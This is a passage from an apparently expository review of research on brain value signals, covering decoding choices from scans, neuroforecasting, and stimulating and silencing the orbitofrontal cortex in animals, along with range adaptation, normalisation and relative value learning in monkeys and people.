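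This result is important because it means the scan held information that the reports did not. But "helped to predict" means that the improvement was statistically significant, which is possible even if the signal changed very few predictions. The scan also came only seconds before the purchase, when the person may have been making up their mind.

In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used brain scans to predict which of two food packages a person would choose. They were right up to 61.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best predictions came from a frontal area that earlier work had linked to healthy eating and from an area that processes vision, so they did not necessarily come from a value signal.

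Predicting a choice from brain activity is harder when the person wasn't choosing during the recording, but some earlier results suggested it might be possible. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) recount in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* that when people judged the age of paintings, faces and houses, activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum still followed how much they liked each one.

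Ifat Levy and colleagues attempted such a prediction in 2011. They first located each person's value areas by having the person decide whether to play lotteries. They then recorded activity in those areas while the person looked at DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries, and used it to predict later choices between pairs of these items. Smith and colleagues question the design because participants also had to decide every few trials whether to buy one of the items, so they may have treated the viewing trials as purchase decisions too.

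Smith and colleagues removed this problem by keeping the choices secret until after the scan. The 27 participants with usable data came in hungry and looked at pictures of 100 snacks, knowing only that they would have to eat some of one snack at the end. After the scan, they chose between snacks in 50 pairs, with each snack appearing in only one pair. The researchers fitted a model for each person on 48 pairs, used it to predict the choices in the other two, and repeated this with different pairs left out.

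Testing on new snacks matters because a decoder can predict choices by recognising a snack instead of reading its value. If the same chocolate bar appeared in training and testing, the decoder could learn how the visual cortex responds to its picture and that this person usually picks it. New snacks prevent the decoder from recognising individual items, but it could still recognise features they share. A model that used the whole brain, as this one did, might detect sweetness and predict quite well for someone with a sweet tooth.

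The model beat guessing for just over half of the participants, with an overall success rate of 68.2%. For the rest, it was right less than 60% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Guessing on 50 choices typically gives a success rate within about seven percentage points of 50%, and reaches 60% about one time in ten. So luck could explain the model's success for a few of the 27 participants, but not for more than half.

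The 68.2% figure still overstates how well the method works, because it leaves out everyone for whom the method failed. If those people averaged 55%, the figure for all 27 would be about 62%.

Where the model worked, its probabilities were fairly trustworthy. They implied that it would be right 72.9% of the time, slightly more often than it was. When it gave a choice a probability 10 points higher, that choice happened about 8 points more often. A decoder that is right 68% of the time is much more useful to someone acting on its predictions if it also shows which ones are less certain.

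Smith and colleagues did not test whether the scan predicted choices better than asking people what they liked. They collected liking ratings, but only after the choices. In the crowdfunding experiment described next, people's ratings were strongly related to what they funded. When people are willing to say what they want, a questionnaire is a strong and almost free alternative to a scan.

### Forecasting what other people will choose

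Brain scans most clearly outperform behaviour at forecasting the choices of people outside the scanner. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they decided whether to fund 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with real money at stake. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their funding targets. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what each participant would fund. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast which films would succeed online; the participants' own choices did not.

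A second study with 32 people and 36 other films replicated the result. Only 14 of those films reached their targets, so always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time, and accuracy figures for such forecasts mean little unless compared with that baseline.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, then compared brain and behaviour in much larger samples. They used scans of 37 people to account for the funding choices of 2,956 internet users, and scans of 40 people to account for the video choices of 992 others. The table gives the share of the variation in an option's popularity that each model explained.

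| Experiment | Laboratory choices only | Brain activity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding | 9.9% | 25.2% | 31.1% |
| Videos | 0.5% | 21.6% | 22.7% |

The brain model used two measurements and the behavioural model only one, which gives the brain model a small advantage, but it also did better on a score that penalises extra measurements. A more serious limit is that the researchers fitted each model to the same options whose popularity it then explained, so the percentages would probably be lower for new films or videos.

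Genevsky and colleagues explain the result by dividing an option's value to a person into two parts:

U = V(shared) + V(personal)

Suppose a film about penguins has a shared appeal of 5, but one participant adds 3 because she once worked in Antarctica and another subtracts 4 because he hates bird documentaries. Their choices reflect the totals, 8 and 1, but the shared appeal is more useful to a forecaster. On this account, the nucleus accumbens responds early and mostly to the shared part, while the medial prefrontal cortex adds personal considerations.

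Two findings support this. First, different people's nucleus accumbens responses to the same options agreed moderately (0.44 and 0.41 in the two experiments, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their medial prefrontal responses agreed less (0.27 and 0.20), and the researchers could not distinguish that agreement from chance. Second, in the crowdfunding experiment, laboratory choices explained 19% of the variation among the internet users who most resembled the participants, but only 8% among those who least resembled them. The brain model explained similar amounts in both groups (21% and 23%).

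The scan contained information that the participants' choices had obscured, but that information was about which films other people would like. Nobody showed that a participant had a preference of her own that her choices failed to express.

### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Before researchers can report that a brain area tracks value, they have to correct for head movement, smooth the images, build a statistical model, define the area's boundaries, and choose a threshold for significance. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a test of how much these decisions matter. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people, who had accepted or rejected gambles with an equal chance of winning one amount and losing another. Each team had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about the data, and no two teams analysed the scans in the same way.

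The teams agreed fairly well on four questions. About 84% found that vmPFC activity fell as the possible loss grew in one group of participants, and only about 6% answered yes to each of three questions about the amygdala. On each of the other five questions, between 21% and 37% said yes. Two of these were about whether vmPFC activity rose with the size of the possible gain, which is close to the finding that the meta-analyses support best. 37% of the teams said it did in one group of participants, and 21% said it did in the other.

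The teams disagreed less than these numbers suggest. Their brain maps were often similar before they applied their thresholds, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found more agreement when they pooled the maps. If the evidence for an effect is moderate, whether a team reports it depends on how strict its threshold is.

This is a good reason to distrust any single scanning study that reports only whether an area "responds to value". The concern applies to the experiment by McNamee and colleagues, whose check without zero bids worked at one threshold and failed at another. Predictions about new choices are somewhat safer because anyone can count how many were right. But a team that tries many analyses and reports the best one can still inflate its success rate, unless it leaves some data untouched until the end.

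### Value mixed with other information

Even if a researcher avoids these problems and can decode value from the vmPFC, the same activity also carries information about the task, the items and the person's decision. McNamee and colleagues, for example, could decode from the central OFC whether an item was food, money or a trinket, in areas that partly overlapped those carrying value.

Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024), in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, argue that this mixture is central to what these regions do. To predict how a choice will turn out, a person needs to know the task state, which includes things they can't see, such as their current goal. The value of a tool, for example, depends on what its owner is trying to do. A hammer is more useful than a spoon for driving in a nail, but not for eating soup.

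In one experiment, people first learned from experience how many points each of four colours and four directions of motion was worth. They then chose between two moving, coloured stimuli, and a cue told them whether colour or motion counted. Suppose colour counts, and the left option's colour is worth 70 and its motion 10, while the right option's colour is worth 50 and its motion 30. The left option is correct, but it would be wrong if motion counted. People were slower on trials like this, so they had not entirely ignored the motion.

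Moneta and colleagues identified the parts of the vmPFC that responded to value and found that activity there could also be used to decode which feature counted. The value signal was stronger on trials where this context signal was stronger. The activity also reflected the best value available under the rule that did not apply (30 in the example). This irrelevant value had less influence when the context signal was strong.

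This comes closer than the market forecasts to reading a value that a choice does not show. When a participant correctly picks the left option, her choice doesn't show what the motion would have been worth. But the experimenters had taught her those values, so they knew what to look for. An unknown value that mattered only under a rule nobody had thought to test would be much harder to find.

The evidence on whether goals reshape the signal is mixed. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, researchers asked people to regulate how they made choices about food and about other people. Activity patterns in the vmPFC predicted an option's overall value in both kinds of choice, and the instructions did not measurably change how well they predicted it. This is encouraging for reading overall value, but it is weak evidence that goals have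 no effect in the vmPFC, since a scan can easily miss a small change in a fine pattern.

The meaning of vmPFC activity can also change within a few seconds. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, scanned 28 people as they accepted or refused offers that combined money with painful electric shocks. While people considered an offer, the vmPFC tracked its value. When they committed to a decision, it tracked their confidence instead, which the researchers calculated from the square of the value. Offers worth +3 and −3 both score 9 on that measure, because people are equally sure about accepting one and refusing the other. A decoder trained on the first few seconds and applied to the next few could therefore mistake a firmly refused offer for one the person wanted.

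Moneta and colleagues find a similar mixture in many-layered artificial networks trained with reward, a method called deep reinforcement learning. Single units in the late layers respond to combinations of value and task state. Value does not dominate the networks' activity, even though they are good at maximising reward. Probe weights that pick out value in one task may therefore fail in another.

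## Stimulating and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Since decoding can't show whether the brain uses a value signal, researchers also interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). They stimulate its cells to see whether choices change, or silence them to see whether the animal can still choose normally. (In language models, steering corresponds to stimulation, and ablation, which removes a signal, corresponds to silencing.)

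These tests can give different results. Suppose a driver is going home with a satnav on. A passenger can read the route from the screen whether or not the driver is looking at it. If the passenger secretly enters a different address and the driver takes a wrong turn, the satnav influences her route. But if the passenger switches it off, the driver may still get home because she knows the way.

### Stimulating offer value cells

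Offer value cells are hard to stimulate selectively because the cells for different juices are mixed together in the monkey OFC. A current that excites the grape cells also excites the apple cells. If both values rise by the same amount, a monkey that was indifferent between two offers should remain indifferent.

Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues got around this in 2020 by using range adaptation, the rescaling of neural responses to the range of values currently on offer. Suppose the grape offers in a session are worth anything from 0 to 10 drops of apple juice, while the apple offers are worth only 0 to 5. Each group of cells spreads the same range of firing, say 20 impulses a second, over its own range of values. Two extra impulses a second then amount to one extra drop of value for grape, but only half a drop for apple. The current raises both values, but it raises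 grape more. The predicted change in the exchange rate ρ is:

change in ρ = (δr / Δr) × (ΔV(grape) − ΔV(apple))

Here δr is the extra firing, Δr is the cells' full range of firing, and the two ΔV terms are the ranges of value on offer, in drops of apple juice. In the example, the change is (2/20) × (10 − 5) = 0.5. A monkey that used to trade one drop of grape for two drops of apple should now require two and a half drops of apple.

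The researchers tested this on two monkeys in 97 sessions. On about half the trials, they passed a 50-microamp current through an electrode in the OFC for one second. As predicted, choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range of values. The shift's correlation with the difference in ranges was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so that difference accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation between sessions. The second monkey's correlation is low, although some scatter is unavoidable because a current won't be equally effective in every session.

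The effect was still there in 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices about evenly. The researchers picked out these sessions to check whether the current had just confused the monkeys, making them fall back on the juice they chose most often, which tended to be the one with the wider range. In 33 cases they also ran two sessions back to back with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the amounts on offer. The shift in choices usually changed with the ranges.

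The shift's dependence on ranges also helps identify the cells responsible. Chosen juice cells do not rescale, and chosen value cells rescale to the larger of the two ranges whichever juice it belongs to, so exciting either group should not favour the juice with the wider range. Of the three groups, only offer value cells adapt to each juice separately, so they best explain the shift. The shift is much stronger evidence that the brain uses the signal than any decoding result.

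### A shifted curve and a flatter curve

Stimulation can also make choices more erratic without changing how much the monkey values the juices. The choice curve separates these effects. The table uses the choice-curve formula from the juice experiments to show how often a monkey would take the apple juice over one drop of grape juice. A higher η means more consistent choices.

| Drops of apple on offer | Normal (ρ = 2, η = 4) | Shifted (ρ = 2.5, η = 4) | Flatter (ρ = 2, η = 2) |
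|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% | 69% |
| 4 | 94% | 87% | 80% |

A single offer may not be enough to distinguish a shift in the choice curve from a flattening of it. At three drops of apple juice, both changes reduce apple choices by about the same amount. At one drop, the shift makes the monkey even less likely to choose apple, while the flatter curve makes it more likely to, because flattening moves every choice closer to 50–50.

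Ballesta and colleagues found both kinds of effect in another experiment in 2020, which showed the monkey the two offers one after the other. Strong currents of 100 microamps or more during the first offer biased choices towards the second, and strong currents during the second offer biased them towards the first. The current seemed to disrupt the valuation of whichever juice was on the screen. The curve also became flatter, but only when the current came during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two.

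This suggested that the OFC compares values as well as representing them. But a current that strong can affect nerve fibres passing nearby, so it might have disrupted a comparison elsewhere. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamps, which should affect very little tissue outside the OFC. There were 91 sessions with two monkeys, 49 with the current during the first offer and 42 with it during the second.

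Weak current during the second offer flattened the curve without changing the exchange rate, but current during the first offer did not flatten it. If the current had made the valuation of each juice noisier, it should have flattened the curve in both cases, so the researchers concluded that it had disrupted the comparison between the juices. The monkeys did not make more errors or respond more slowly, as they might have if they had lost interest. They also did not rely more on simple habits such as choosing one side or repeating their last choice.

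The argument is good but not conclusive. To compare the offers, the monkey also has to remember the first one, and a current that disturbed this memory during the second offer could flatten the curve in the same way. Oddly, the effect appeared at 5 to 15 microamps, disappeared at 25 and 50, and returned at 125. The researchers suggest that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory cells, which upsets the balance the comparison depends on, but they describe this as speculation. They also say that other brain areas may contribute to the comparison.

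WashU's press release about the 2020 experiments, *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, calls the values computed in the OFC "a necessary part of making a choice". The experiments show that changing the signal changes the choice, but they do not establish that the signal is necessary. To test that, researchers have to remove the signal.

### Rats that choose normally without it

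Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse used optogenetics to silence neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the neurons, and the experimenter can then silence them for a few seconds by shining a laser through an implanted fibre.

The rats chose between food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets on offer, and the rat touched the screen showing the offer it preferred. Like the monkeys, the rats had stable exchange rates between flavours, and their choices across different pairs were transitive.

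Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, silenced the outer part of rats' OFC, the region usually considered the best match for the area where monkeys have offer value cells. The rats' choices did not change. Failed silencing is unlikely to explain this, because the silencing did impair the rats in a devaluation test, which also depends on this region. In that test, an animal learns that a cue predicts a food, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, and a normal animal then responds less to the cue.

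Since human scans more often find value signals in the inner part of the OFC, the laboratory silenced that part next. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) compared trials with the laser on and off in six rats. As a further control, they blocked the cable on some days so no light reached the brain. Across 50 pairs of sessions, the rats' average indifference point was about 1.65 pellets of the less preferred flavour for one of the preferred flavour, whether the laser was on or off. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The slope of the curve didn't change either.

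Many of the rats' preferences were weak, which could have hidden a loss of value information. A rat that no longer knew what the flavours were worth might treat all pellets alike, which would move its exchange rate towards 1, but the rate of a rat with weak preferences is already close to 1. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the 19 pairs of sessions in which preferences were weakest. The average exchange rate was 2.03 with the laser off and 2.04 with it on. Silencing did disrupt the same rats' performance on a task in which each reward takes more work than the last, so the laser had some effect on the brain.

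### Mice and rats that don't

Kuwabara and colleagues got the opposite result when they silenced the outer OFC in seven mice by using light to excite its inhibitory cells. The exchange rate between sugar water and plain water rose in some sessions and fell in others, and the choice curve became flatter in every mouse. Light alone had no such effect in three control mice.

Without a working OFC, most of the mice relied more on simple rules. Silencing increased the tendency to favour one side in five of the seven, and strengthened the influence of the previous choice in five. The mice could still pick a spout and lick it, but the drinks' value had less influence on which one they picked. The virus had spread to some neighbouring areas, but among the five mice compared, those with more of it in the outer OFC were more impaired.

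A difference between mice and rats can't fully explain the conflict, because the experiments in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) used rats. The rats chose between blackcurrant-flavoured and lemon-flavoured water while the researchers silenced one of four brain regions. Silencing the OFC in 12 rats made the choice curves flatter and slowed easy choices. A rat's preference between the flavours also no longer matched its usual one.

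Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, or only the OFC's connections to it, also made choices less sensitive to the amount of each drink but left flavour preferences intact. Silencing the OFC's connections to part of the thalamus had no effect. The OFC therefore seems to send information about amounts through the striatum, while flavour preferences may depend on another route.

When the researchers showed the rats one cue at a time instead of offering a choice, the rats still responded faster to cues for larger rewards, even with the OFC silenced. They evidently still had some information about what each cue was worth, but could no longer use it reliably to choose between two options.

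### Partial impairments in monkeys and people

In monkeys, silencing has a milder effect. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which two monkeys chose between options that each offered one, two or four drops of reward for one, two or four rounds of work. The researchers then injected a neuron-silencing drug into both sides of the OFC, at places where they had recorded value signals. The monkeys chose the worse option more often than after an injection of salt water, but only when the two options were close in value. The drug reached only part of the OFC, so silencing all of it might have done more damage.

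People with vmPFC damage show a similar pattern. The review *Economic and social values in the brain* describes a patient known as EVR, who could spend hours deciding where to have dinner, comparing seating plans, menus and management. He would drive to each restaurant to see how busy it was and still be unable to choose. But group studies usually find smaller problems. In some studies, though not all, patients make intransitive choices more often than other people, and the effects are small.

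According to the review, vmPFC damage makes values less stable without destroying their order. Suppose a patient values three snacks at 6, 5 and 4 on average, but each value drifts up or down by a point or so between choices. She will sometimes choose the first snack over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, but her preferences will be consistent over many choices. The review suggests that other regions, including the ventral striatum, may make up for the loss.

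The evidence is more consistent for tasks in which values change. Patients with vmPFC damage have trouble learning that a good option has become bad, and they may keep choosing cues for a food after they have eaten their fill of it. *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior* (Liu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes the outer OFC as critical for this kind of adjustment. However, injuries rarely follow the boundaries between regions, so studies of patients provide little evidence about which part of the vmPFC or OFC is responsible.

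### Why the results conflict

The researchers who ran the blackcurrant experiments suggest habit as one explanation for the earlier null results. A rat that has seen the same offers hundreds of times might memorise the correct response to each pair of pictures and stop comparing values. Their own rats first learned each cue separately and saw pairs of cues only in the choice sessions.

Schoenbaum's laboratory tested this explanation in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference* (Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020), giving trained rats familiar pairs of flavours in unfamiliar amounts, such as three pellets against six. The rats chose as consistently as they did on familiar offers, even in the first few trials, which they should have struggled to do if they had memorised responses to particular pictures. Silencing the outer OFC made no difference.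 Silencing the inner part may have had a slight effect, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers then offered pairs of flavours that the rats knew separately but had never had to choose between. Even normal rats needed time to settle on an exchange rate, and silencing the outer OFC made this harder. This fits poorly with the idea that the brain stores a value for each flavour on a common scale. If it did, a rat could just compare the two stored values, as we could work out the exchange rate between mangoes and pears from what each is worth in biscuits.

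The same laboratory had found a similar contrast when familiar foods changed in value. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, reported that rats changed their choices immediately after eating their fill of one food, and that silencing the OFC disrupted this adjustment. So the OFC may be necessary for working out or revising a preference but not for acting on an established one. This fits the human evidence well but doesn't explain the results in mice. Kuwabara and colleagues' mice chose between the same two drinks in every session, so their preference should already have been established, but silencing the OFC still disrupted it.

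Kuwabara and colleagues blame weak silencing for the 2017 null result. Exciting inhibitory cells often shuts down a region more completely than the method used in the rats, and the virus tends to work less reliably in rats than in mice. The rats also did the choice task first, so the virus had more time to take effect before the devaluation test, which did show an impairment. The 2020 experiment weakens this explanation, because the researchers waited 10 to 12 weeks after surgery and their silencing was strong enough to impair choices between new pairs. But partial silencing could still disrupt a difficult choice while leaving an easier one intact.

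The tasks also differed, since the mice had their heads fixed and chose by smell, while the rats moved freely and chose by sight. Even the two groups of rats had different training, and the experimenters targeted somewhat different parts of the OFC. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

Redundancy between regions could explain why the OFC is sometimes dispensable. Value signals are widespread, and if several regions can support the same choice, silencing one may change very little. Gardner and colleagues favour this interpretation of their results. But regions with similar signals can't always compensate for each other. The striatum carries signals very similar to those in the OFC, yet silencing either region impaired choice in the blackcurrant experiments. The two seem to have worked partly in sequence rather than as substitutes.

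Impairments are also ambiguous. When the OFC suddenly goes silent, regions that normally receive its signals may stop working properly, even if they could eventually adjust to losing them. Patients have had time to adjust, which could be one reason their impairments are often small.

Whether the OFC is necessary therefore depends on the choice. The rats needed its outer part to settle on an exchange rate between two flavours they had never compared, but not to choose between familiar flavours in new amounts. Researchers can decode offer values from the OFC in monkeys and shift their choices by stimulating it, but monkeys with part of it silenced still choose well when one option is clearly better. So a value signal that researchers can decode and use to shift choices may not be necessary for those choices.

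## The same option in a different context: what happens to the brain's value signal

In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported that a neuron's response to a piece of apple could depend on which other food was available. They taught two monkeys to associate each of three pictures with a food: a raisin, a small piece of apple or some cereal. The monkeys preferred raisins to apple and apple to cereal, and chose the preferred food on at least 90% of test trials. During the recordings, each trial offered only one food, but each block of trials used two of the three. One cell in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) fired before the monkey got apple in blocks that mixed apple with cereal. In blocks that mixed apple with raisins, it stayed quiet before apple and fired before raisins.

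Of 65 cells that distinguished between the foods, 40 responded differently to a food depending on which other food it was paired with. Of these 40, 27 fired more for whichever food the monkey preferred in that block, and 13 fired more for the other one. Most of the remaining cells responded to raisins or to cereal regardless of the pairing.

Suppose we fit a decoder to the 27 cells during raisin-and-apple blocks, where high firing means raisin. The decoder would mislabel apple as raisin in apple-and-cereal blocks, because the cells fire strongly for apple there. It would still rank the two foods correctly within each block.

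In 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found menu invariance, but they mixed their pairs of juices from trial to trial. Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair for a whole block, which gave the cells time to adjust, so the two results may not conflict.

### Two ways to rescale a value

A cell can fire only so fast, so under range adaptation it spreads its limited activity over the values currently on offer:

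r = r(max) × (V − V(min)) / (V(max) − V(min))

Here r is the cell's firing above its baseline, r(max) is the maximum of r, and V is the value of the offer. V(min) and V(max) are the lowest and highest values in the current block.

Divisive normalisation instead compares an option with everything on offer at that moment:

rᵢ = r(max) × Vᵢ / (σ + V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ)

Here rᵢ is the response to option i, Vᵢ is its value, n is the number of options, and σ is a positive constant that controls how quickly the response levels off. With σ = 1, an option worth 2 produces half the maximum response next to an option worth 1, since 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5. Next to an option worth 7, it produces a fifth of the maximum.

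The offer value cells' response to one juice did not depend on the other juice in the same trial. This menu invariance is evidence against divisive normalisation in those cells, but normalisation may occur elsewhere. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (Yamada, Louie and colleagues, 2018) describes normalised signals in the inner part of the OFC.

Either kind of rescaling can mislead a decoder. Suppose a cell adapts fully to the range of offers, and its maximum response, r(max), is 1. When offers run from 0 to 2 drops of juice, two drops produce a response of 1.0, so a decoder fitted in this block learns to multiply the response by 2. If the offers then change to run from 0 to 10 drops, two drops produce a response of 0.2, and the decoder estimates 0.4 drops.

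| Drops on offer | Response when offers run 0–2 | Response when offers run 0–10 | Decoder's reading in the 0–10 block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 drops |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 drops |
| 5 | not offered | 0.5 | 1 drop |
| 10 | not offered | 1.0 | 2 drops |

Every reading in the second block is a fifth of what it should be. The readings within that block are in the right order, but the reading for five drops there is lower than the reading for two drops in the first block.

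Value signals in human brain scans also depend on context. In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, people chose between a fixed immediate payment and various delayed ones, whose subjective values covered either a narrow or a wide range. Activity in a network that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the ventral striatum fitted range adaptation. Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz found in *Relative reward processing in primate striatum* that nearly half of the monkey striatal neurons they studied responded differently to a reward depending on the other rewards available in the same block of trials.

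### Adaptation that stops partway

Real cells do not follow the table exactly. In *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) recorded cells in two monkeys as they chose between juices, and changed the range of values halfway through each session. The cells adapted to both the highest and the lowest value on offer, but only partially.

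Partial adaptation causes a smaller decoding error than full adaptation, but one that is harder to correct. Suppose we fit a decoder when offers range from 0 to 10 drops, then use it when they range from 0 to 2. If the cells don't adapt, the decoder reads 2 drops correctly. If they adapt fully, it reads 2 drops as 10. If they adapt halfway, as though the range were 0 to 6, it reads 2 drops as 3.3.

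To correct the error, an experimenter needs to know the lowest and highest values on offer, how far the cells have adapted to the new range, and whether they are still adapting. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the offers and can measure the rest. The range is less clear for someone walking through a supermarket.

The decoder's constant would need correcting as well as its weights, because the partial adaptation left the cells' minimum activity higher in some ranges than in others. In Conen and Padoa-Schioppa's simulations, a higher minimum also made choices more erratic, so adapting in this way seems to have some disadvantage for the brain.

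### Why a monkey's exchange rate stays the same

If cells rescale and the monkey simply compares their firing rates, its preferences should change with the range of offers. Suppose grape offers run from 0 to 2 drops and apple offers from 0 to 5. With full adaptation, one drop of grape produces half the maximum response, and so do 2.5 drops of apple, so the monkey would trade one drop of grape for 2.5 of apple. If the apple range doubled to 10 drops, it would trade one drop of grape for 5 of apple, although the juices taste the same.

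Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, tested this prediction in 220 sessions with two monkeys. In each session they halved or doubled the range of one juice between two blocks. If the monkeys had compared raw firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices should have been about twice as high in one block as in the other, but the average ratio of the two exchange rates was 1.006.

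So the brain must correct for the adaptation somewhere between the offer value cells and the choice. Rustichini and colleagues propose that the connections from these cells change strength along with the range. In a simple version of their model, the monkey chooses grape when

K(grape) × r(grape) − K(apple) × r(apple) > 0

where K is the strength of each group's connections to the cells that make the choice. If K grows in proportion to the range, the two changes cancel. Two drops of juice then count as 2 × 1.0 = 2 in the narrow block and as 10 × 0.2 = 2 in the wide one. Rustichini and colleagues left it to future experiments to test whether the connections really do this.

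If they are right, firing rates alone don't determine the value of an offer, because the connections between neurons carry part of the information. A decoder that uses only firing rates can therefore misestimate that value by a factor of five, even when the animal's preferences haven't changed.

Adjusting to the range of values on offer helps the brain tell similar offers apart. If a cell spread 20 impulses a second over every value the monkey might meet, say 0 to 100, offers worth 1 and 2 would differ by only a fifth of an impulse per second, and random variation would hide the difference. In another experiment, Rustichini and colleagues found that choices were less consistent in sessions with wider ranges (the correlations were −0.41 and −0.26 in the two monkeys). On a scale where 0% means always taking the better offer and 100% means choosing at random, the monkeys lost about 5% of the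 value at stake through inconsistent choices. The loss rose to 55% in a calculation that made the choice curve ten times flatter to imitate cells with a fixed, very wide range.

The correction may not always be complete. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that if the connections adjusted more slowly than the cells, the lag could produce effects like anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences how much people will pay. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that monkeys' utility curves, which relate the size of a reward to its worth, shifted with the rewards on offer. Exchange rates between juices could still stay fixed if the curves for both juices shifted together.

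### Preferring a small loss to a small gain

Context can have a larger effect when people learn an option's value in one setting and then use it in another. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) scanned 28 people as they learned by trial and error about abstract symbols shown in fixed pairs. In winning pairs, one symbol paid 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In losing pairs, one symbol cost 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. For some pairs, participants also saw the outcome of the symbol they had not chosen.

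After the last session, participants chose between all possible pairings of that session's eight symbols, with no money at stake. The worse symbol in a winning pair was worth +12.5 cents on average, and the better symbol in a losing pair was worth −12.5 cents. When participants had seen the outcomes of both options during learning, they chose the better losing symbol more often across the test than the worse winning symbol. The difference works out to about 0.6 standard deviations (t = 3.2). This reversal did not appear when they had seen only the outcome of their own choice.

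The best explanation was a learning rule that judges each outcome against the average for its pair:

δ = R − V − Q

Here R is the outcome, V is the average payoff of the pair, Q is the symbol's current value and δ is the prediction error that updates it. The average is +25 cents for a winning pair and −25 cents for a losing pair. Once learning is complete, the worse winning symbol has a relative value of 12.5 − 25 = −12.5, and the better losing symbol has −12.5 + 25 = +12.5, so the losing symbol has the higher relative value even though its average payoff is lower.

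This rule helps with learning. Someone who avoids a loss gets nothing, which is hardly a reward on an absolute scale but is a gain relative to an expected loss of 25 cents. This would explain why participants learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to win money.

The participants' choices were only partly relative, though, like the responses of the monkeys' OFC cells. On a fully relative scale, the best winning symbol and the best losing symbol are both worth +12.5, but participants chose the winning one more often in the test.

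The relative model also fitted activity in the vmPFC better than the absolute model did, even though Palminteri and colleagues had picked the area using the absolute model, which should have favoured the absolute model. Late in learning, vmPFC activity was higher for winning pairs than for losing pairs when participants saw only their own outcomes. When they saw both outcomes, the difference was not statistically detectable. With 28 people, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but a decoder that relied on this signal would have had trouble distinguishing winning pairs from losing pairs in that case.

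Here no later stage of processing seems to have corrected the values. This may be because the monkeys already knew the juices when the range changed, whereas Palminteri's participants may never have stored the absolute values.

### Learning for a comparison that may come later

People can learn values that are more absolute if they expect to need them. In *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands* (Juechems, Altun and colleagues, 2022), 46 people advised a manufacturer of replica antiques and cars. They learned the market prices of six items, which came in three pairs. One group then chose only within those pairs, while the other also chose between items from different pairs. Both groups then learned about six new items in identical ways and took a surprise test on every possible pairing.

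The group that had experience of mixed pairs did better on this test by 0.77 standard deviations. The most informative choices were between an item worth about 280 and items worth 300 and 320. Participants had learned about the 280 item next to one worth 250, and about each of the other two next to something better. People who had only chosen within pairs tended to prefer the 280 item to both of the others. The group with experience of mixed pairs weakly preferred the more valuable items, although the difference between the groups fell just short of significance for the choice between 280 and 300.

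A preregistered online experiment with 224 people and a different kind of payoff found a smaller advantage on the full test, of 0.31 standard deviations. In both experiments, participants who expected mixed comparisons also gave direct estimates of each item's value that were closer to an absolute scale.

Juechems and colleagues suggest that a single formula could cover the whole spectrum:

learned value of item 1 = V₁ / (1 + w(V₁ + V₂))

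The learned value is absolute when w is 0 and fully normalised by the pair when w is 1. On this view, w depends on what the person expects to do with the values. It also varies between people, since many who had only chosen within pairs still seemed to learn fairly absolute values. Two people with identical experience of the same items could therefore need different decoders.

### Experience against description

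In the studies described so far, participants learned about all the options in the same way. In *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making*, Basile Garcia, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues summarise nine experiments they published in 2023. Participants first learned by trial and error how often various symbols paid off. They then chose between a symbol and a lottery whose odds were shown on the screen. This is like choosing between a film by a favourite director and an unknown film with excellent reviews.

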